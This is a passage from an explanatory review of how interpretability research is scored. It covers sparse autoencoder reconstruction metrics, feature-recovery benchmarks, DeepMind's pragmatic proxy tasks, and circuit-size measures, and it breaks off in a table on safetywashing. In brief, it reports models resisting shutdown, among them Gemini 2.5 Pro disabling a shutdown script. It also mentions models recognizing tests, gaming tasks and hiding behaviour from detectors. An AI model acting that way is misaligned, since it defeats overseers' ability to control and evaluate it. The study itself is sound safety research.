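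An SAE whose latents are the two true features perfectly reconstructs inputs that contain only one of them. In the 9 percent of inputs that contain both, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1, so its average error over all inputs is 0.09. A second SAE has a single latent that points midway between the two features. It perfectly reconstructs inputs that contain both, but captures only half of the squared length in the 2 percent that contain just one, so its average error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Each feature is present 10 percent of the time and contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the variance, so the total variance is 0.18. The correct SAE therefore has an explained variance of 1 − 0.09/0.18 = 0.50, and the merged one has 1 − 0.01/0.18 = 0.94.

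A researcher who relied on the score would discard the correct SAE and keep the one whose merged latent responds identically to fiction alone and falsehood alone. That latent can't pick out falsehoods outside fiction, which are the ones that matter for safety. The standard penalty on the sum of latent values also favours merging, even without a fixed limit on active latents, because when fiction and falsehood occur together, the two true latents add 2 to the sum and the merged latent adds only √2 (about 1.41).

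Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produced this effect in a larger experiment with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents and compared it with one built from the true features under the same limit. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE mixed features that tended to occur together.

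### Data with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many features SAEs miss in a harder case. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them. The features occurred independently, so the SAEs had no correlations to exploit. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active at a time, matching the data. The paper then matched each feature to the latent closest in direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

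The tests covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values for each input, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents, and the smaller sets must reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves.

In the simpler version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71. However, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

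Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common, and the way variance is distributed across features helps explain why. The most common features were present in about 6 percent of inputs and the rarest in about 3 in a million. If frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between these limits, the most common tenth of the features accounts for roughly 63 percent of all occurrences and about the same share of the variance. An SAE can therefore get most of the available score by recovering a small minority of features. A feature that is present only when a model has an unusual opportunity to deceive someone would add almost nothing to the score.

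*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with more of the structure that researchers expect in language models. Many of its 16,384 features tend to occur together or form hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Of the designs tested, Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what is still unexplained, had the highest explained variance but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka recovered features best despite reconstructing poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery of features fell.

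Explained variance can also track feature recovery. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, each with 20 and with 100 active latents. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, and Matryoshka came last on both measures at both settings. The two teams therefore disagree about whether Matryoshka is the best or the worst design, though they used the same benchmark with different training settings. Because the data is artificial, they can check explained variance against feature recovery. Someone who trains SAEs on a real language model has only the explained variance score and cannot tell whether it tracks recovery.

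### One direction can supply most of the score

Some models also produce a few enormous activation values that are largely the same whatever the input. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, which raises its explained variance. On Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left unexplained 33 percent of the variance in all other directions combined. Those directions hold only about 0.11 percent of the total variance, so the unexplained third is about 0.04 percent of the total.

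This defect is easier to fix than merged features. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training, add it back to the reconstruction afterwards and report the error in the other directions separately. This reduced the error in those other directions by 33.9 percent on Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent on the other models they tested. The size of the problem also varies. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's released collection of SAEs, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is only about twice the reported share.

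The repair also made the most influential latents more stable. Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from a different random start and checked whether the 50 latents whose removal most damaged a model's predictions recurred. Before the repair, about 47 of the 50 had no counterpart in the most affected models. After it, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 recurred. Across all latents, however, still only 44 to 68 percent recurred. If a model has one true set of features, then either a third or more of the latents in a typical SAE do not belong to it, or each training run finds a different part of it.

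### Why the same damage can mean more in a larger model

Researchers also measure what reconstruction errors do to the model itself. They replace the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The usual summary is *loss recovered*:

(H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the log-perplexity of the intact model, H\* is the log-perplexity with the SAE in place, and H₀ is the log-perplexity with the activations set to zero. This measure has the advantage of counting errors only if they affect the output. But setting a whole layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any SAE scores well in comparison. If H is 2, H\* is 2.5 and H₀ is 12, loss recovered is 9.5/10, or 95 percent. The 0.5 increase in log-perplexity is still very large. On OpenAI's own test text, the entire improvement from GPT-3.5 to a model that produces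 new mathematics was about 0.23.

The increase in log-perplexity is more informative than loss recovered, but it is still hard to compare between models. A small model might have 1,000 mechanisms that each lower log-perplexity by 1 on one prediction in 10,000. If an SAE loses all of them, average log-perplexity rises by 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1. A larger model might have 100,000 mechanisms that are more specialized, each lowering log-perplexity by 1 on one prediction in a million. Losing all of these also raises the average by 0.1, although a hundred times as many mechanisms are gone. Common words and grammar account for most of the average, and a model can predict these well with a small part of what it has learned.

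The damage can also be measured by how much training computation it undoes. Suppose that the log-perplexity that training can remove halves with every hundredfold increase in computation. An increase of 0.1 is then equivalent to training with about 53 percent of the original computation for a small model with 1.0 left to remove, about 30 percent for a model with 0.5 left, and about 11 percent for one with 0.25 left. When OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 in 2024, the modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A researcher who holds the measured damage constant from one model generation to the next may therefore be explaining a shrinking share of what the models have learned.

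### SAEs with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual scores with a control experiment. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, but stopped some parts from learning. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed at theirs, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. If high scores show that an SAE has found meaningful features, these versions should score much worse than fully trained SAEs.

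Besides explained variance, the researchers used three tests:

- For interpretability, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing at random gives 0.5.
- For probing, they pick the one latent that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and predict the concept from that latent alone. Chance is again 0.5.
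- For editing, they transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

In the headline results, the versions with random parts scored close to trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different versions, and no single version matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for BatchTopK show.

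| Score | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version can also learn a great deal, even though its directions must stay close to their random starting points. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

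The version with a random decoder has a different weakness as a control. Its encoder still learns which inputs should activate each latent, and the probing and interpretability tests depend only on that. The version with a random encoder is the fairer comparison for these two tests, and the gap is wider there. It scored 0.64 on probing, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw activation coordinates in the same layer, without an SAE. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

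Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, the researchers made 30 statistical comparisons for each score. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Training therefore improves the scores, and it improves explained variance most reliably. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even clearer difference for models of satellite data, where trained SAEs left 2.7 percent of the variance unexplained and SAEs with random decoders left 22 percent. But the experiments on artificial data show that an SAE can learn to reconstruct without learning the features, so a score can be very sensitive to training and still be weak evidence that the SAE found real features. The other three scores were meant to provide that evidence, but an SAE with random parts can achieve much of what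 they reward.

### From better scores to practical use

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most work on SAEs measured only sparsity and reconstruction. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, including how well the SAEs separate concepts and how well they help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design but made most of them worse at separating concepts.

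One cause is *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one fewer latent by including "mammal" in its latent for "pig". Its "mammal" latent then responds to other mammals but not to pigs. The reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who relies on the "mammal" latent to find mammals will miss the pigs without knowing it. If the latent were for deception, it might miss the cases an investigator most needed to see.

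Most SAEBench metrics require concepts that people have already labeled, which are a tiny fraction of what a model represents. Matryoshka's advantage in removing unwanted correlations did not appear on a smaller model. The SAEBench paper advises against combining the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) later audited six of the metrics and found that several were noisy or did not track the recovery of known features.

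A more direct test is whether SAEs do a useful job better than simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing, which means predicting a property of a text from a model's activations as it processes the text. They collected 113 tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and asked whether adding SAEs to five ordinary methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they selected the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another.

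With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Having more methods to choose from can make results worse because a method may win on the first set of examples by luck. The researchers also tried scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels and test examples that differed from the training examples. SAEs gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions, although the researchers had expected them to help because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead.

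### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, reasoned similarly that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's attempt to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained their detectors with some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

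A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single latent could not fit even the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 latents fitted those examples well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

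The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. It scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Using the reconstructions lowered this score by about 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new data. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that made almost no difference on the training data but mattered on the new data. Explained variance is an average over ordinary text, so it would not reveal this difference.

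The team did not regard one failed task as decisive, because "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. But other groups had found similar results for probing, steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the team thought that a large advance in interpretability should beat simple methods more easily. The team reduced its work on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

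The team later judged that it had learned little from the reconstruction scores in its SAE research, which had occupied much of 2024. It had found designs with lower error but did not know what the lower error meant. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody could say how low the error had to be for SAEs to be good enough for any particular task. The team had learned far more from tasks like the one with harmful requests, and it cited this in arguing more generally for measuring interpretability by such tasks.

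### The defence of SAEs

The same team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for finding things that nobody was looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher has to know what to look for, but an SAE needs no labels. While preparing the test with harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the detectors could have succeeded without recognizing harm. SAEs have also helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and uncover a hidden goal that others had planted in a model.

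This kind of success matters for long-horizon agendas because future systems may fail in ways nobody has thought to label. But it is hard to credit to SAEs alone, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. The successes also do not provide a measure of progress, because a list of discoveries does not show what the SAEs missed, and neither does explained variance.

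Some failures may come from a poor choice of L0, the average number of latents active on each input. In 2025 experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs learned the true features when L0 was right and mixed them when it was too low or too high. They propose finding the right value by measuring how much the latents overlap with the activation. Most features are absent from a typical input, so most latents should overlap very little with the activation. If many overlap substantially, they are probably mixtures. In artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0, and in Gemma-2-2B, SAEs did best on probing at the L0 this method selected. By this standard, most SAEs in common use have too few active latents, so some of the disappointing results may be correctable.

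Better settings are unlikely to fix everything. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a higher L0 helped, but even at the highest L0 available to them, their SAEs did not beat simpler methods. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, three of the four designs failed even though L0 was correct from the start. On SynthSAEBench, the best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 as a detector of true features, against 0.974 for probes trained with labels. (F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a reason to keep working on new designs. The features in their data really are directions, so the problem must be with the SAEs and not the superposition hypothesis.

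Korznikov and colleagues likewise say that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. High explained variance with poor recovery shows that the score is unreliable, and an unreliable score can underrate a good method as well as overrate a poor one. In the example of fiction and falsehood, the SAE with the true features scored 0.50. If someone had already trained an SAE that recovered a language model's features, researchers who selected for reconstruction could have discarded it without knowing. For the same reason, defenders of SAEs cannot cite explained variance as evidence that the method is improving.

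## Circuit size against proxy tasks: two ways to score interpretability

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, both of which had invested in SAEs, proposed different ways to measure progress in interpretability. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and would judge its work by success at practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. Leo Gao of OpenAI disagreed, arguing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of personal opinion, that complete understanding is still worth pursuing and that researchers can already measure how close they are to it.

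Gao has two reasons for wanting complete understanding. First, developers often can't tell from behaviour alone what a model is doing, for instance whether it is scheming. Second, they are more likely to predict when a safety method will stop working if they know why it works, which matters for methods meant for systems very unlike today's. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs.

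### Gao's two tests

The first test scores explanations of single features. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron tracks how deeply code is nested in brackets. The researcher uses this explanation to predict the neuron's activation at every token, replaces the real activations with these predictions, and measures how much worse the network becomes at predicting text. Gao's test penalizes vague descriptions, which can pass the guessing test that researchers use for SAE latents. The network loses any information that the neuron carries and the description omits, so its predictions get worse.

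The second test is for circuits. To measure *circuit faithfulness*, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives, then disable only the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. They call this disabling *ablation*, and the result depends on what they substitute for the missing activations:

- In zero ablation, they set the activations to zero.
- In mean ablation, they freeze each activation at its average, so that it no longer varies with the input.
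- In causal scrubbing, the strictest of the three, they substitute values that the same part of the network produced on other inputs. If the explanation treats two values as having the same meaning, swapping them must also make no difference.

According to Gao, every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that the field is far from exhausting its metrics, and expects progress to consist of passing stricter and stricter tests. But a paper whose circuit passes a stricter test looks no more impressive if the circuit is no smaller than the last one, so researchers have little reason to write it. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more. That leaves part of the measuring to reviewers, because no score compares the value of a large circuit that passes a strict test with that of a small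 circuit that passes a weak one.

### Training models to have small circuits

A month before this exchange, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits smaller by changing the models. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They tightened this limit gradually until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. In an ordinary, "dense" model, each neuron connects to everything in the neighbouring layers. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

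The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes (single neurons or channels) it can delete, weighing errors on the task against the number of nodes it keeps. It freezes each deleted node at its average activation over the training text. The algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, that connect its nodes. The main score is the geometric mean of circuit size over the 20 tasks, which prevents one huge circuit from dominating.

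The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance on that task.

Gao and colleagues then plotted circuit size against each model's loss on ordinary text, a measure of its capability. Making a model sparser without changing its total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The plot clearly shows which of two training methods is better by these measures. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team considers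 them unlikely ever to reach the level of leading models.

The circuits are simple enough to describe in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) copies that record to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough.

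An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would make the model omit one closing bracket. Both the pruned and complete models made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because it could easily have failed.

Gao measures the field's progress against a well-known 2022 result, a circuit for *indirect object identification* in GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The 2022 circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and does not cover the layers of ordinary neurons. Gao reports explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

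The newer test is also somewhat stricter. In the older work, researchers froze the deleted parts at their average over sentences from the task. That average still contains whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit gets this information without computing it. The newer test uses an average over all the training text, which contains much less of this information.

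As Gao concedes, the two results are still hard to compare, because the 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while OpenAI's researchers built new ones to have small circuits. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train new models a downside of the approach, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to avoid this downside by training a sparse model alongside a dense one and learning to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

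The paper calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Its researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also say their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on text in the style of children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. Drori then checked whether the original models used these circuits.

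In one check, the pruning algorithm had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task. The circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and "when leo went to the woods," with "is". The algorithm found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, where the next word is "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to have learned the nonsensical task.

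For example, suppose that after a woman's name, one node adds 5 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 5. These effects cancel, so the full model has no tendency to output "when". If the algorithm deletes the second node, the first produces "when" by itself, and a researcher who looks only at size and accuracy will conclude that the model has a one-node circuit for something it never does.

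Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The original model was right on 81 percent of such sentences, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Yet pruning often produced a circuit that used the second rule and got nearly all of these sentences wrong. Circuits pruned from different random starting points behaved entirely differently on them.

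These checks used zero ablation, while OpenAI had used mean ablation, so they do not directly show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. Drori had switched to zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits for the same accuracy. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a single project. Drori concludes that researchers should not simply try to get better accuracy from smaller circuits, and that the finding about sparse models needs retesting with a more faithful pruning method.

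A commenter proposed such a method, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to disable. In the two-node example, the adversary would leave the second node on, and the false circuit would fail. The adversary needs some restrictions, because otherwise it can exploit random noise to make faithful circuits fail too.

### Google DeepMind's criterion

Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to use *proxy tasks*, objective tasks that can be tried on today's models and that track a more distant goal. It considers a proxy task good if success would make a researcher believe that the distant goal had come closer. The team would not count a 16-fold reduction in circuit size as progress by itself.

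To illustrate this criterion with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks a new lie detector has a 20 percent chance of working on much more capable models. A detector that would work on them has a 90 percent chance of passing a test on today's models. If a detector that wouldn't work on them still has a 60 percent chance of passing, a pass raises the researcher's estimate only to 27 percent. If that chance is only 10 percent, a pass raises the estimate to 69 percent, so the second test is a much better proxy task. But nobody has measured how often detectors that will fail on future systems pass today's tests, so two careful researchers can disagree about whether a given task meets the criterion.

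The team starts with a broad goal and narrows it to a specific task. In its main example, developers want to evaluate how well aligned future models are. This requires models to behave the same whether or not they are being tested, which becomes the project's intermediate goal, or "North Star". The proxy task is to take a current model that behaves better when it recognizes a test and suppress that effect, as Anthropic had recently done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers then have to check that they have removed the model's recognition of the test and have not caused bad behaviour as a side effect.

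Projects may also start from curiosity, but the team tries to spend no more than about two weeks on these before looking for a task that would confirm the findings. If researchers can't find one, they should move on. For any task, they should try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons for changing direction. First, models now do many things that safety researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognizing when they are being tested and gaming their tasks, and researchers can test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Second, progress on complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. SAEs still had large errors, and there was no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to use at the frontier. The team also wants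 its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility of very powerful AI within two to five years.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda adds that a finding can be true without being useful. A proxy task is meant to test whether a finding is both, while even a rigorous measure of circuit faithfulness tests only whether it is true.

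The team wants others to judge reverse-engineering by what it makes possible, not to abandon it. A proxy task can be a test of understanding, such as predicting how a model will respond to a specially designed input. By that standard, the long list that made OpenAI's bracket counter fail is a success if understanding such circuits brings some safety goal closer. The two sides agree more on what would confirm an explanation than on the value of a smaller circuit without such a test.

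### Can anyone fully understand a large model?

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that complete understanding is possible even in principle, since a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. A researcher might instead aim to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Networks also show *self-repair*, in which other parts compensate for a disabled one, so ablating an important part can make it look unimportant. If the goal is only to get more reliable answers than today's, the commenter saw little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic approach.

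Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff. ARC avoids part of the objection because it does not require its explanations to be understandable to people, though its own tests show that even networks with a few hundred parameters can be hard to explain. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that capable models may do complex things in ways that cannot be described simply.

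Another commenter argued that partial methods can ultimately achieve less than full understanding. Many of them find a signal of bad behaviour, such as a detector's output, and then train the model to reduce it. This rewards the model for hiding the behaviour from the detector as well as for stopping it. With full understanding, developers could correct the cause, and hiding might be harder. Developers can delay the problem by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of training directly against it. The advantage of full understanding is plausible, but no one can measure it yet, because no one fully understands any model for which the comparison would matter.

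### Do today's tasks resemble later problems?

Google DeepMind notes that proxy tasks are also subject to Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". This detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a task could diverge from the goal, and to replace the task if it does. This catches only divergences that someone thinks of and can test on current models, so it misses those that first appear in later systems.

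*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) describes another way the approach can fail. Researchers could judge a project both by what they learn about a model and by whether they improve a practical result, but the practical result is easier to see and tends to determine which projects continue. Slow work on a model's internals has to compete with simple methods that ignore them, and research that would have produced understanding may lose. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which use a language model to translate activations into text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text may describe things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the text.

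The worry is reasonable where understanding would take many years to become useful. It applies less to Google DeepMind's actual criterion, because a team can choose tasks that require understanding, and because SAE researchers had plenty of freedom to pursue understanding while their main metric was a poor measure of it. Some readers of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that nobody could have planned the work of Newton or Darwin around its eventual benefits. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already do.

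The hardest objection is that methods that work on today's models may not transfer to future ones. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods will definitely stop working at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. One such method is to write the first words of a model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought this works largely because current models don't check for it, and suggested training a model organism to recognize the trick and testing whether the method still works. Tasks built to resemble future problems could be more informative than problems today's models have, because future systems will be more aware of their situation and may be scheming.

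Those defending the post replied that real problems are more realistic, and that a researcher who freely explores an artificial model may find only quirks of its construction. The two sides largely converged, agreeing that real models are better for open exploration and that an artificial model can be useful for testing one specific property expected in later systems. With either kind of task, researchers still have to guess what those systems will be like.

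Circuit research also depends on such a guess. OpenAI's sparse models will probably never match leading models, so they can help with those only if the same patterns recur in large, dense networks. The bracket trick worked on dense models, which is evidence for this at small scale. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) give Google DeepMind's version of the guess, that progress on current models will carry over to the first systems that greatly speed up AI research because the two are probably similar enough.

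### Results in 2026

Circuit researchers now check more carefully whether the circuits they find are real. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights over all the training text, using an automated pipeline of language models. This addresses a weakness of circuits found on one narrow task, whose components may do something else on other inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with SAE latents, and traced circuits through the neurons. If this holds widely, researchers may be able to find compact circuits in existing models without sparse training.

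*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a less encouraging result about a tool that researchers use to trace circuits in large models. In a toy network with a known mechanism, the tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. If a model behaved well because it inferred that it was being tested, an explanation with this defect could leave out that inference, which is the part an investigator would most want to see.

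More of the pragmatic side's work is in practical use. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability. Shah and Farquhar, of Google DeepMind's safety team, say its interpretability researchers have helped build detectors that guard Gemini against misuse, and AI agents that report how a training method has changed a model's behaviour. Several of the company's alignment projects have already used these agents.

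The team has also investigated whether suspicious behaviour comes from bad intent. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was trying to follow conflicting instructions. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation did not hold even for other models of the same period.

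These results are useful, and several of them have users, unlike any measure of circuit size. But they are mostly evidence about present-day models. A misuse detector that works in Gemini has met its target, but that doesn't show whether similar detectors would catch a scheming system. Shah and Farquhar describe the same gap in their work on evaluating alignment, where projects are usually important or tractable but rarely both. They consider automated audits very tractable but are unsure whether these matter for the most serious risks. They think evaluations that a deceptive model could not defeat would matter a great deal, but they see no tractable way to build them.

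## Safety benchmark scores and misbehaviour rates

Large developers already run alignment evaluations on their new models and publish the results as benchmark scores or rates of misbehaviour in test scenarios. A better result can mislead. The new model may simply be more capable, which raises many safety scores whether or not anyone worked on safety, or it may behave well because it has recognized the test.

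### Separating safety from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their name for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They make a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
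2. They use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This one sum captures about 71 percent of the variation in the table, and its value for each model is the model's capability score. The scores include 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.
3. They run the same models on a safety benchmark, reverse its scale if necessary so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

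A Spearman correlation compares only the two rankings. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

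Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was hardly distinct. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
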